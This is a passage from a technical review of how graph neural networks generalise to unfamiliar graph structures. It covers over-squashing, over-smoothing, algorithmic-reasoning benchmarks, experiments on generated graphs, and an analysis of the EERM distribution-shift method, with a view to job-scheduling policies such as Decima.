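Adding layers extends the network's reach, but each node's embedding then has to hold information from more nodes. The number of nodes within *K* steps can grow exponentially with *K*, while the embedding's size is fixed. Alon and Yahav named the resulting loss of information over-squashing.

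They tested this on binary trees whose edges all point to the root. Each leaf has a letter and a number, the root has a number, and the network must output the letter of the leaf with the matching number. The letters and numbers change from tree to tree, so information from every leaf has to reach the root. For a tree of depth *r*, the number of cases to tell apart is

$$\frac{(2^r)!}{2^{2^r-1}}$$

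A vector of 32 ordinary floating-point numbers holds 1,024 bits, which is enough at depth 7 and too little at depth 8:

| Depth of the tree | Messages from leaves to the root | Bits needed to tell all cases apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | about 8 |
| 5 | 32 | about 87 |
| 7 | 128 | about 589 |
| 8 | 256 | about 1,429 |

Networks of that width failed much earlier. The graph convolutional network, a common type, reached only 70% accuracy at depth 4, and none of the four types tested could fit the data perfectly at depth 5. These accuracies are on the training trees, so the networks could not fully learn even the examples they were trained on. Even a width of 512 was enough only up to depth 7.

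Alon and Yahav explain the gap by arguing that gradient descent may not find a solution even when one exists. *Non-convolutional Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proposes another cause. It may be the kind of function these layers compute, because the vector is far from full at depth 5. One model in that paper follows random walks instead of aggregating neighbours. It scored 100% up to depth 5 but did no better than the others beyond depth 7. The counting argument therefore proves that a limit exists but does not explain most of the observed failures.

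A second way to describe over-squashing asks how much a node's embedding changes when a distant node's features change. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, quote the simplest bound, which Topping and colleagues proved in 2022. If *u* is *r* steps from *v* and each node holds a single number, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_v^{(r)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}}\right| \le c\,(A^r)_{vu}$$

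Here *A* is the adjacency matrix, weighted by the aggregator, and *c* depends on how steeply the network's functions can rise. For a mean aggregator, the matrix entry is the chance that a random walk of *r* steps from *v* ends at *u*. That chance is 1/2 from the source of the fan to its sink, 1/64 from one end of the chain of eight to the other, and about 3 in 10²⁴ between the ends of a chain of 80. If messages run only from child to parent, each task in the chain has a single sender and the entry is 1 at any length.

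The constant *c* can offset some of the decay. Di Giovanni and colleagues show that wider layers and larger weights raise the bound, but they raise it for every pair of nodes at once, which risks overfitting. Adding layers beyond the distance between two nodes generally doesn't help, because the gradients used in training tend to vanish.

The signal in the chain is weak even though no node receives many messages. This is one reason Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, want to drop the term over-squashing. They separate computational bottlenecks, where many messages end in one vector, from topological ones, where a graph has a narrow passage. A fan with 600 parallel tasks has a computational bottleneck after a single layer, since the source receives 600 messages at once. Adding shortcut edges can widen a narrow passage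 but also increase the number of messages.

Shortcuts do help in some cases. In a test of predicting small molecules' properties, Alon and Yahav linked every atom to every other in the last layer only, and the error fell by 42% on average across six types of GNN. Longer reach doesn't explain the improvement, since the networks could already reach across at least 90% of the molecules, and networks with ten layers did no better. Linking all atoms in every layer, which throws away the molecule's structure, raised the error by 1,500%.

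A shortcut that takes less computation is to add one node linked to all the others. On the binary trees, *Rewiring with Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that this did about as well as letting each layer gather messages from two to three steps away. All the information that passes through the extra node still has to fit in one vector.

### Embeddings that grow alike

Over-smoothing is a separate problem, in which node embeddings become more similar as layers are added. If two linked nodes hold 0 and 1 and each takes the average of the two, both end up with 0.5 and no later step can tell them apart. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes over-smoothing to depth and over-squashing to the shape of the graph. With over-squashing, a node lacks information about distant nodes, but its embedding may still differ from its neighbours'.

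Many papers treat over-smoothing as inevitable and as the reason deep GNNs do badly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica dispute both claims. In their experiments, the differences between embeddings grew with depth in a network with a sum aggregator. In several other networks the differences collapsed, but doubling the weights made them grow instead, although rescaling embeddings doesn't make nodes any easier to separate. Much of the evidence that embeddings collapse also comes from untrained networks. Vanishing gradients or overfitting may instead explain why a deep GNN loses accuracy.

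### Letting the number of steps vary

An ordinary three-layer network would need four more layers to cover the chain of eight, and these would have to be trained because each layer has its own weights. A recurrent GNN uses the same layer at every step, so it can take seven steps on the chain of eight and 79 on the chain of 80 without adding new weights.

The network then needs a way to decide when to stop. One option is a learned stopping rule, a small network that takes the embeddings after each step and outputs whether to continue. If it was trained only on jobs up to eight levels deep, it has never had to continue for 79 steps, so it can fail on deeper jobs even if the layer itself works. Other designs run until the embeddings stop changing, and many benchmarks give the network the correct number of steps. A scheduler can also provide this number, since the depth of a DAG is easy to compute.

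Message passing in dependency order, from children up to parents as in Decima's encoder, needs no stopping rule at all. In the notation of Mao and colleagues, with $e_v$ for the embedding of task *v*, $x_v$ for its features and the sum running over its children,

$$e_v = g\Big(\sum_{u} f(e_u)\Big) + x_v$$

Here *f* and *g* are the encoder's two learned functions, which are the same at every task. The number of times information passes through them always matches the depth of the job, so information from the last task reaches task 1 after seven passes in the chain of eight and after 79 in a chain of 80.

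This also has drawbacks. The steps must run one after another, so a deep job takes longer to encode than it would with three layers. Information about everything downstream of a task must still fit in one vector, which has 16 numbers in Mao and colleagues' example. A task's embedding contains nothing about its parents or parallel branches. Decima supplies some of this missing information through a summary node for each job, which has all the job's tasks as children. Some later networks for DAGs add a second pass in the opposite direction.

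Another option is to keep a vector for every pair of nodes and update the vector for (*a*, *b*) using those for (*a*, *k*) and (*k*, *b*), for every third node *k*. Each repetition can join two routes found by the previous one, so *L* repetitions can cover routes of up to 2^*L* edges. In principle, three repetitions are enough for the chain of eight and seven for the chain of 80. But the work per repetition grows with the cube of the number of nodes. With 1,000 tasks, each repetition must update a million pairs and check a billion combinations.

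### Steps repeated more often than in training

Repeating a step solves the problem of reach, but the later steps receive inputs that were absent from training. Step 50, for example, takes the output of step 49, which a network trained on shallow graphs has never received as input. A small fault can therefore go unnoticed in training and grow over the extra steps.

Suppose Decima's encoder computes critical paths, but its learned functions multiply each child's value by 1.01. The encoder returns 8.3 for the chain of eight tasks, which is close to the correct 8, but about 122 for the chain of 80. Every neighbourhood in the longer chain is familiar, but the same error compounds over more steps.

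Most of the evidence on this comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains networks to imitate known algorithms. Its main benchmark, CLRS-30, covers thirty textbook algorithms. Networks train on at most 16 items and are tested on 64. SALSA-CLRS, a successor with sparser graphs, tests on up to 1,600 nodes. Training often uses hints, which are the correct states of the algorithm at each step.

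Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, report how one standard network, the pointer graph network, fares on SALSA-CLRS. Breadth-first search spreads out from a source one step at a time and records from which neighbour it reached each node. The table gives the percentage of nodes, and of whole graphs, that the network got right:

| Nodes in the graph | Breadth-first search: nodes | Breadth-first search: whole graphs | Shortest paths: nodes | Shortest paths: whole graphs |
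|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 89.5 |
| 80 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 3.3 |
| 160 | 99.6 | 66.3 | 92.0 | 0 |
| 800 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 98.5 | 0 | 84.5 | 0 |

A network can get most nodes right and still get few whole graphs entirely right. A node accuracy of 98.5% means about 24 wrong nodes in a graph of 1,600. Where no one has reported whole-graph accuracy, *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) estimates it by raising node accuracy to the power of the number of nodes. For a network that gets 95.19% of nodes right on 64-node graphs, the estimate is about 4%. Which measure matters for a policy depends on how many of the embeddings affect its choice.

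These test graphs are larger as well as deeper, so the scores don't isolate the effect of repetition. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, come closer. They trained recurrent networks on breadth-first search with 6,000 small graphs, 99% of which were at most five steps deep, and tested them on graphs up to 403 steps deep. Each network's hint was the set of nodes reached so far.

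On sparse mazes, all 23 training runs of the main network stayed exact even at that greatest depth, so a learned step can keep working over runs many times longer than those in training. Results were worse on chains of 64 dense clusters, each with 16 nodes that all link to one another, which were 77 steps deep on average. In 6 of the 23 runs, the network was correct at first but then marked nodes as reached long before the search got to them. All six had reproduced every hint on every training graph.

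The cause was a slow drift in the internal state of unreached nodes. The network's input included each node's degree, and degrees as high as those in the clusters were rare in training. These high degrees pushed the state a little towards "reached" at every step. In the training graphs, the search nearly always ended by step five, before the drift could cause errors. Resetting the state every four steps repaired five of the six networks, and replacing the degree with a typical value repaired all six. The same six networks made no such errors with clusters of four or eight nodes, even though those graphs were about as deep, so the failure needed both unusual density and many steps.

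Removing the degree input made every run exact, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. But when Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the degree and replaced means over neighbours with sums, 15 of 23 runs failed on the deep, dense graphs. Some of the benchmark's own networks, which have no degree input, failed differently. They began to mark nodes as reached too early, always at step 18 or later and at nearly the same step on sparse and dense graphs. Among runs that had fitted small graphs well, this happened in 3 of 7 for one network and 1 of 10 for another. The study covers a single algorithm, so these rates may not apply to others.

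### Designs that generalise fully

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's own network scored 100% on all six algorithms they tried, at every size from 16 to 1,600 nodes. It limits errors by restricting its computation. After each step, every node and edge must be in one of a fixed, finite set of states, so small errors can't build up. Each node takes a message from exactly one neighbour. The network keeps numbers such as edge lengths outside the embeddings, and can only compare them or apply a few fixed operations to them, such as adding or copying. Because the number of possible transitions is finite, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check them all and guarantee correct results on graphs of any size.

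The network also received hints at every step in training, and it was given the correct number of steps. Breadth-first search was the only algorithm tried without hints, and no run was perfect even on the validation graphs. The best networks used their states to label nodes by distance from the source, a method that failed at distances greater than the number of states.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos report a similar success for sorting in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026). Their discrete network, trained on sequences of up to 16 items, sorted sequences of 64 and 128 items without error. They also found that the benchmark's standard network often had the sorted result well before the algorithm would have produced it. That network had learned a shortcut instead of the algorithm's steps, even though its training included hints.

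Networks that keep a vector for each pair of nodes rely less on hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports an average score of 96.64% on CLRS-30, against 76% to 83% for the earlier GNNs it lists, and found that removing the hints improved results on most tasks.

The latest figures, from November 2026, are higher still. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports 97.04% without hints, and 97.98% with settings chosen for each task, some of them after seeing results. Mohsenvand traces failures on large inputs to three causes. The first is that attention, a weighted average over candidates, spreads its weight more thinly as candidates are added. If the right candidate scores 5 points above all the others, it gets 91% of the weight when there are 15 other candidates but only 13% when there are 1,000. The second is that the gaps between candidates shrink until the learned scores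 can't distinguish them. The third is that errors carry over from step to step.

The strictest version of Mohsenvand's network keeps only the best candidates and compares how many there are. It passes on the yes-or-no results of those comparisons and rebuilds everything else from the original input at each repetition. That version was exact for depth-first search on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. On SALSA-CLRS, the pointer graph network had got only 38% of nodes right at 80 nodes. Training data still affect the accuracy of Mohsenvand's network, which rose from 90.0% to 97.1% on finding strongly connected components after Mohsenvand added small graphs on which several saved copies of the network disagreed.

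Even without hints, all these networks learn from correct final answers supplied by an existing algorithm, whereas Decima has only rewards to learn from. The pair-based designs also still need a lot of computation. The work in each repetition grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and for depth-first search the number of repetitions has to grow with the graph.

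## Experiments on generated graphs

The theorems about unseen neighbourhoods do not establish how often training produces a network that fails. Researchers test this on graphs they generate, because in real data the structure rarely changes without something else changing too. They choose the number of nodes and the rule that places the edges, and compute every label with one fixed formula. If the error rises when only the edge rule changes, the change in structure caused it.

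The most common choice is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, which has *n* nodes and links each pair with probability *p*. The average degree is

$$\bar{k} = (n-1)\,p$$

Adding nodes therefore changes either the average degree or *p*, but an experiment can hold each one constant in turn and compare the errors.

### Labels from a random teacher

Yehudai and colleagues used a student-teacher design. They gave one GNN, the teacher, random weights and used its outputs as labels. They then trained a second GNN, the student, to reproduce those labels. The student had as many layers as the teacher, each twice as wide, so some setting of its weights matches the teacher on graphs of every size. If the student fails on new graphs, the reason can't be that no solution exists or that the labeling rule has changed.

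The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, which gives an average degree of about 12 to 15. Every student reached an error of almost zero on new graphs of this kind. Yehudai and colleagues then varied the graphs in four ways:

- They tested on graphs of 50 to 150 nodes with *p* still at 0.3. The error grew with size, and a further test showed the same up to 500 nodes.
- They lowered *p* as the test graphs grew, to keep the average degree constant. The error was far smaller.
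- They kept the test graphs at 150 nodes and added larger graphs to the training set. The error fell as the training sizes approached 150.
- They tested on graphs of 100 nodes with *p* between 0.05 and 0.5. The error was lowest at 0.15, where the average degree is about 15.

The last test is the most informative because its graphs are all the same size, twice that of the training graphs. The students did best when the degree matched that of the training graphs, and worse when it was higher or lower.

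The gap is large. The table gives the errors of three-layer networks on graphs of 100 nodes, for two types of GNN with a sum aggregator. The second type is the graph isomorphism network (GIN). The errors are scaled differently for each task, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task | First type, degree doubled | First type, degree matched | GIN, degree doubled | GIN, degree matched |
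|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the teacher at each node | 3,500 | 0.02 | 1,384 | 0.96 |
| Match the teacher on the whole graph | 18,000 | 0.04 | 5,487 | 0.04 |
| Predict each node's degree | 348 | 0.0012 | 73 | 0.33 |
| Count the edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 | 420,000 | 6.7 |

A single layer with the right weights can compute a node's degree exactly. The three-layer networks learned to do so on the training graphs, but their method stopped working when the degrees doubled.

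These averages are a poor guide to a typical run, though. The error of 3,500 in the first row has a standard deviation of 9,240. If one student in ten had an error of 35,000 and the other nine had none, the average would be the same and the standard deviation would be about 10,500. Some students may have performed quite well on the doubled degrees.

Deeper networks did worse. Yehudai and colleagues attribute this to *d*-patterns, because a deeper network encounters more of them that didn't appear in training. Growth in the size of the outputs could also explain it. If the average degree rises from 13 to 30, each sum layer multiplies the size of its outputs by about 2.3 relative to training, so three layers multiply it by about 12. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

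The experiments do show that the number of unseen patterns is the wrong measure here. In a random graph with an average degree of 13, nearly every node has a unique 3-pattern, because the pattern records the degrees of its neighbours' neighbours. Even new graphs from the training distribution therefore consist almost entirely of unseen 3-patterns, yet the three-layer students performed well on them. Their performance depended on how similar the new patterns were to the old ones.

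Extra layers also increased the error on a harder task, predicting the size of the largest clique (a set of nodes that all link to one another). The nodes were random points in a square, with an edge between any two points closer than a set distance. Doubling the number of points without changing this distance doubles the average degree. When Yehudai and colleagues did this, going from one layer to three raised the error from 402 to 2,325 for the first type of network and from 367 to 634 for the GIN. When they shortened the distance to keep the average degree constant, the extra layers raised the error by less than 25% for both. But no network with a fixed number of layers can solve this task at every graph size, so some of the error is not due to training.

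Networks trained on large graphs failed in the same way on small ones. On test graphs of 50 nodes, the logarithm of the error was 1.87 after training on graphs of 90 to 100 nodes and 4.36 after training on graphs of 190 to 200. A scheduler trained on wide jobs may therefore not handle narrow ones.

### Which training graphs help

Xu and colleagues, who proved that networks extrapolate linearly outside their training range, kept the test graphs the same and varied the family of training graphs. One task was to find the highest degree in a graph, using a network with a maximum readout, which suits the task. They trained each network on 5,000 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes from a single family, then tested it on random graphs of 50 to 100 nodes with edge probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

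Networks trained on trees, complete graphs or random graphs extrapolated well. Those trained on rings, ladders or graphs where every node has degree 4 had higher errors because the training graphs within each family all have the same label. The label is the graph's highest degree, which is 2 in every ring, 3 in every ladder of this size and 4 in every graph of the last family. A network can therefore fit any one of these families perfectly by always outputting the same number, without using the edges.

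Xu and colleagues present the results as confirmation of their theorem, which requires the training graphs to vary in four quantities. Complete graphs don't meet that condition because all their nodes have the same degree, which makes the highest and lowest degrees equal and reduces the four quantities to two. Yet complete graphs worked well as training data, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for success but evidently not necessary.

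The other task was to find the length of the shortest path between two nodes, using a network with a minimum in both the aggregator and the readout. The error was high after training on very sparse or very dense graphs and lower in between. Xu and colleagues suggest that training at these extremes leads to degenerate solutions. In a tree, for instance, there is only one route between two nodes, so the network never has to compare routes. In a complete graph with random edge lengths, there is nearly always a short route of one or two edges, so the answers vary little.

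Dense graphs were thus good training data for one task and poor for the other. The choice of training graphs mattered even though both networks already had the right non-linear step built in. Whether a family of graphs is varied enough depends on the task, because the graphs must vary in the properties that the task depends on. For a scheduling policy, nobody knows those properties in advance.

### Average degree on a map of graphs

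These experiments cover a few families of graphs. Lee and Yoon (2022), in *Towards Better Generalization with Flexible Representation of Multi-Module Graph Neural Networks*, generated 3.6 million graphs to cover the possibilities more evenly. They measured six properties of each graph: the average path length, how often a node's neighbours link to each other, and the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of its node degrees. They mapped the graphs by compressing these properties into two dimensions, then trained networks on about 1,000 graphs from one small region of the map and tested them on graphs from all over it.

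In the main task, every node has a variable that is either +1 or −1, with its own bias and a pull towards or away from each neighbour's value. The network estimates the probability of each value at each node. Each network did well beyond the region it was trained on, in a long band across the map where the graphs' average degree matched that of its training graphs. The same band appeared when networks trained on 16-node graphs were tested on graphs of 36 and 100 nodes, and it appeared with other tasks and other types of GNN. This agrees with the student-teacher experiment. The networks still did well after quite large changes in size and other properties, as long as the average degree stayed similar.

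The average degree isn't enough when degrees vary a lot within a graph. In preferential attachment graphs, each new node links to a fixed number of existing nodes and is more likely to link to those that already have many edges. As such a graph grows, its average degree barely changes, but its hubs keep gaining edges. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks to count edges in graphs of this type with 10 to 50 nodes, then tested them on graphs with up to 500. Networks with two or three layers became less accurate as the test graphs got larger.

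*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) reports similar results for neural networks that learn how fast each node's state changes, given the states of its neighbours. It trains them on graphs of 64 nodes and tests them on graphs of up to 8,192. The models were fairly robust to changes in structure, especially when the new graphs had more even degrees, but more uneven degrees limited how well they generalized. The fan of eight tasks is an extreme case of uneven degrees.

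### Ranking nodes in unfamiliar networks

Sana, Mantica and Imbrici tested transfer between families in July 2026. In *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation*, they trained GNNs to rank nodes by two measures of importance:

$$b_i = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}, \qquad c_i = \frac{N-1}{\sum_j d_{ij}}$$

The first is betweenness, where $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between nodes *j* and *k*, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those paths that pass through node *i*. The second is closeness, where *N* is the number of nodes and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from *i* to *j*. In the chain of eight tasks, the middle two score highest on both.

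The score is Kendall's τ, which compares the network's ranking with the true one. It is the share of node pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sana and colleagues trained one set of networks only on Erdős–Rényi graphs of 200 nodes. The other two families were Barabási–Albert graphs, which are preferential attachment graphs with large hubs, and graphs divided into communities of about 20 nodes. For betweenness, Sana and colleagues also trained a network on all three families and included a baseline that ranks nodes by degree, without learning.

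| Ranking method | Erdős–Rényi | Barabási–Albert | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, trained on Erdős–Rényi only | 0.861 | 0.811 | 0.552 |
| Betweenness, trained on all three | 0.878 | 0.920 | 0.861 |
| Betweenness, ranked by degree | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Closeness, trained on Erdős–Rényi only | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.285 |

On the community graphs, the network trained on one family ordered about 78% of pairs correctly for betweenness, but only 64% for closeness. On graphs from the family it was trained on, the figures were 93% and 94%.

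Mixed training removed most of the drop for betweenness. The mixed training set contained community graphs, so they were no longer unfamiliar. More data can't be the reason, because the mixed set had 1,120 graphs and the original had 1,400. The result shows that one network can handle all three families, but not that mixed training would help on a fourth.

Ranking nodes by degree beat the network trained on one family in all three columns, and was slightly better than the mixed network on community graphs. The training graphs therefore supported a rule that transfers well, but the network learned something else that fitted them about as well and failed on other graphs. Degree isn't a general solution either. In the chain of eight, for example, degree is the same for the middle tasks and the tasks next to the ends.

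Sana and colleagues attribute the drop to community structure, where a few bridge nodes carry the paths between groups. But in their 200-node graphs, each node has about 6 links inside its community and 9 outside it, so nearly every node is a bridge. The average degree is also about 15, compared with 30 in the training graphs and 28 in the Barabási–Albert graphs. The lower degree could also explain the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Repeating it with the average degree held constant would show which change was responsible.

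The scores on unfamiliar graphs also seem to depend heavily on the training run. The same five-layer network appears twice in a comparison of designs. It scored 0.827 and 0.798 on the familiar Erdős–Rényi graphs, but 0.679 and 0.351 on the unfamiliar community graphs. A good score on familiar graphs is therefore not enough to tell which of the two trained networks will do better on community graphs.

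Sana and colleagues also ran their trained models, without retraining, on three real graphs: the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, emails within a research institution, and the power grid of the western United States. Betweenness scores ranged from 0.603 to 0.782. Closeness scores ranged from 0.108 to 0.703 and were especially low on the power grid. A score of 0.108 means the model put about 55% of node pairs in the right order. Power grids have long paths, and the closeness model has only seven layers, which limits how far away it can use information from, so this probably contributed. Limited reach can't explain the failure on community graphs, where nodes are typically two or three steps apart. Sana and colleagues leave mixed training for closeness to future work.

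Because τ gives every pair of nodes equal weight, it does not directly measure how well a policy would choose. A policy that always picks the top node would be unaffected by errors lower down, but could fail badly despite a high τ if the top few nodes were in the wrong order.

### Mixed training doesn't always help

Lee and Yoon had tried something similar and got the opposite result. They combined two of their training sets, one with low degrees and one with higher degrees. The resulting network did well in two bands of the map, but it was less accurate in each than the network trained for that band alone, even though it had twice as many training graphs.

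They traced this to the messages inside the network, which became larger and much more variable after training on both sets. To fix this, they gave the network two update functions instead of one, which lowered the error in both bands.

The difference may arise because Sana and colleagues rescale the vectors in their betweenness network after every layer, which keeps the vectors' size similar at any node degree. The tasks also differ, since errors that shift all scores together leave a ranking unchanged but make probability estimates wrong. No one has tested these explanations side by side. For now, mixed training looks useful, but someone who adds wide jobs to a scheduler's training set should check that the scheduler still does well on narrow ones.

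### Rewired edges and shrinking embeddings

An experiment by Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, helps to show whether structure still matters when the average degree can't change. They trained a GNN to high accuracy and froze its weights. Then they removed a share of the edges in each input graph at random and inserted the same number elsewhere. This kept the numbers of nodes and edges the same, and therefore the average degree.

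As Qiu and colleagues rewired more edges, accuracy fell, and so did the norm (length) of the embedding vectors. Because both changes were gradual, the researchers proposed using the norm to measure how far a graph has moved from the training data.

Their explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. For example, suppose a layer copies the first two numbers of its input twice each and drops the third. The input (1, 0, 0) gives an output of length √2, while (0, 0, 1), which has the same length, gives zero. Under this explanation, familiar graphs produce vectors in the directions the layer amplifies, and unfamiliar graphs produce vectors that lie partly in directions to which it barely responds. Qiu and colleagues found that the weight matrices of two types of GNN had a few large singular values and many small ones, as the explanation requires.

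The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. In one dataset of generated graphs, a small motif determines the label and the rest of the graph is irrelevant. Random rewiring can destroy the motif, and then no network could recover the label, so the experiment is partly a test of missing information. This is less of a problem for another dataset, where the graphs are syntax trees of sentences and the label is the sentence's sentiment, because rewiring a tree leaves all the words in place.

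Small embeddings also appear to be a symptom rather than the cause. When Qiu and colleagues added a term rewarding large embeddings to ordinary training, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four datasets.

A small embedding norm doesn't warn of every unfamiliar structure. Rewiring keeps the average degree constant, so it can't produce the growth in magnitudes that a sum aggregator causes on wider graphs. An alarm triggered only by small embeddings would rate the fan as unusually safe for a network trained on chains. With a sum readout, the norm also depends on graph size. Two separate copies of a familiar job have an embedding twice as long as one copy's, even though every neighbourhood is familiar. An alarm triggered by unusually small or large norms would catch the fan, but it would also go off for the two copies.

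### How large the shifts are in practice

Experiments on generated graphs can show that doubling the average degree makes a graph neural network fail, but not how often degrees double in a data centre or a power grid, because the researcher chose the doubling. Lee and Yoon placed seven real benchmarks on their map and found that most occupied a small part of it, generally at low degrees. Of the real benchmarks they examined, only CLRS, the collection of textbook algorithms, had a clear shift in average degree between training and test graphs. The shifts in the student-teacher experiment are severe compared with those in the benchmarks. But benchmarks depend on what data their makers collected and how they split it, so they are a poor guide to what a deployed policy will encounter.

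The damage from a given shift also depends on the graphs it starts from. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and Bernárdez, 2025) presents a generator that produces families of graphs with chosen properties, and compares many architectures on them. Robustness varied strongly with the architecture and the kind of graph used in training. Good results on a model's training graph were a poor guide to its results on new graphs.

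The *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (2026), a competition, uses the same generator and varies three properties independently: the average degree, how unevenly edges are spread over nodes, and how often linked nodes belong to the same class. This gives twelve kinds of graph, with three training runs on each. A design like this could separate the effects of degree and community structure, which Sana and colleagues' experiment does not. The competition's tasks are finding communities and counting triangles, so it tests predictions rather than decisions.

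## Benchmarks on real graphs, and what Wu et al. 2022 tested

Hattay and colleagues cite *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, by Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), for the worry that a change of topology can break a whole representation. The paper defines a general problem of distribution shift on graphs, proposes a training method for it, and tests the method on six real datasets. None of those tests changes only the topology. Other benchmarks come closer to doing so, because they choose the training nodes or graphs by a structural property, such as size or degree.

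### The worst environment

Many real datasets consist of one large graph. In a citation network, for instance, the nodes are papers, and the task may be to predict each paper's subject. Wu and colleagues turn such a graph into many training examples by giving each node *v* its own ego-graph, $G_v$, which contains everything within *L* steps of *v*. If *L* is the number of layers in the GNN, the ego-graph covers the node's receptive field.

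They then suppose that the data come from different environments. An environment *e* stands for any unrecorded circumstances that affect the data, such as the year or place of collection. The aim is a model *f* whose error is as low as possible in the environment where it does worst:

$$\min_f \max_e \; \mathbb{E}_{G \sim p(G \mid e)}\left[\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid G_v, e)}\, \ell(f(G_v), y)\right]$$

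Here |*V*| is the number of nodes and ℓ is the loss on one node, so the bracketed term is the average loss over the graph.

A topology shift fits this description, since one environment could produce chains and another fans. A change in node features also fits, and so does a concept shift, because the rule $p(y \mid G_v, e)$ may depend on the environment. Wu and colleagues say that no one can solve a problem this general without further assumptions, because training data come from only a few environments. They assume that each ego-graph contains some information that predicts the label equally well in every environment. The relation between the label and everything else in the ego-graph can change arbitrarily.

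### A feature that stops working

A small example about citations motivates their method. The venue where a paper appeared is a reliable clue to its field. The paper's citation count also depends on its field, but in a way that varies between environments. Let $x_1$ be the reliable feature, $x_2$ the unreliable or "spurious" one, and *y* the label, with all three as plain numbers. For a node with no neighbours, the example reduces to

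$$y = x_1 + n_1, \qquad x_2 = y + n_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The environment's effect, ε, averages 0 and has a standard deviation of *s* across environments.

The model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Its error is then

$$(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)\,x_1 + (\theta_2 - 1)\,n_1 + \theta_2 n_2 + \theta_2 \varepsilon$$

The four terms are independent, so the mean squared error over all environments is

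$$(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2\, \mathbb{E}[x_1^2] + (\theta_2 - 1)^2 + \theta_2^2 + s^2\theta_2^2$$

The first term vanishes when $\theta_1 = 1 - \theta_2$. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives

$$\theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+s^2}, \qquad \theta_1 = \frac{1+s^2}{2+s^2}$$

With *s* = 1, ordinary training puts a weight of 2/3 on the reliable feature and 1/3 on the spurious one, as in Wu and colleagues' first proposition. They call a weight of 1 on the reliable feature and 0 on the spurious one ideal, because the environment then doesn't affect the error.

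In most environments, though, the ordinary weights do better than the ideal ones. At *s* = 1 their mean squared error is (5 + ε²)/9, while the ideal weights always give 1. The ideal weights do better only if ε is above 2 or below −2, which happens in about 5% of environments if ε follows a normal distribution. Using the spurious feature therefore gives better average performance, and the case against it depends on caring about the worst environment.

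This derivation uses no edges. Wu and colleagues state the result for a graph, but their proof replaces the average over a node's neighbourhood with the node's own value, which is exact only for a node with no neighbours. Neighbours change the weight on the spurious feature. If *k* nodes all link to one another and share the same ε, the weight is 1/(2 + *ks*²), or 1/6 for four nodes at *s* = 1. But the mechanism is the same for every *k*, and it would work equally well on a two-column table with no graph.

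The example is also a concept shift, because the best prediction for the same input changes with ε. For a node with $x_1$ = 0 and $x_2$ = 3, the best prediction is 1.5 if ε is 0, but 0 if ε is 3. The move from chains to fans, by contrast, is a covariate shift.

### What zero variance guarantees

Wu and colleagues' second proposition says that the variance of the error across environments reaches its minimum if and only if the weights are 1 and 0. Half of this is wrong in the one-node case. For a given ε, the mean squared error is

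$$(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2\, \mathbb{E}[x_1^2] + (\theta_2 - 1)^2 + \theta_2^2 + \theta_2^2\varepsilon^2$$

Only the last term depends on the environment, so the variance across environments is $\theta_2^4\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon^2)$. As long as ε² varies, this is zero exactly when $\theta_2 = 0$, whatever the value of $\theta_1$. For example, a model with both weights at zero predicts 0 for every node. It is useless, but it performs equally badly in every environment, so the variance is zero. In the published proof, setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ to zero leads to the condition that the weights must add up to 1. In the one-node case the variance doesn't depend on $\theta_1$, so that step gives no condition.

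This doesn't invalidate the method, because its objective also includes the average error, multiplied by a constant β. The average error pushes $\theta_1$ towards $1 - \theta_2$, but it also restores some of the weight on the spurious feature. If ε follows a normal distribution with *s* = 1 and β is 1, that weight falls only from 0.33 to about 0.30. With β at 0.01, it's still about 0.12. In this example, the combined objective reduces the dependence on the spurious feature but never completely removes it.

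### How EERM works

Measuring variance across environments takes several environments, and a dataset with one graph has only one. Wu and colleagues' method, Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), creates artificial ones by editing edges. It has *K* editors. Each takes the training graph *G* and adds or deletes a limited number of edges, and the GNN then computes its average error on each edited graph. REINFORCE, the algorithm that also trains Decima, adjusts the editors so that these errors differ as much as possible. After several such updates the GNN takes one training step to reduce

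$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[L(G^k, Y)\big] + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(G^k, Y)$$

where $G^k$ is the graph from editor *k* and *L* is the GNN's average error on it. The two sides then repeat the contest.

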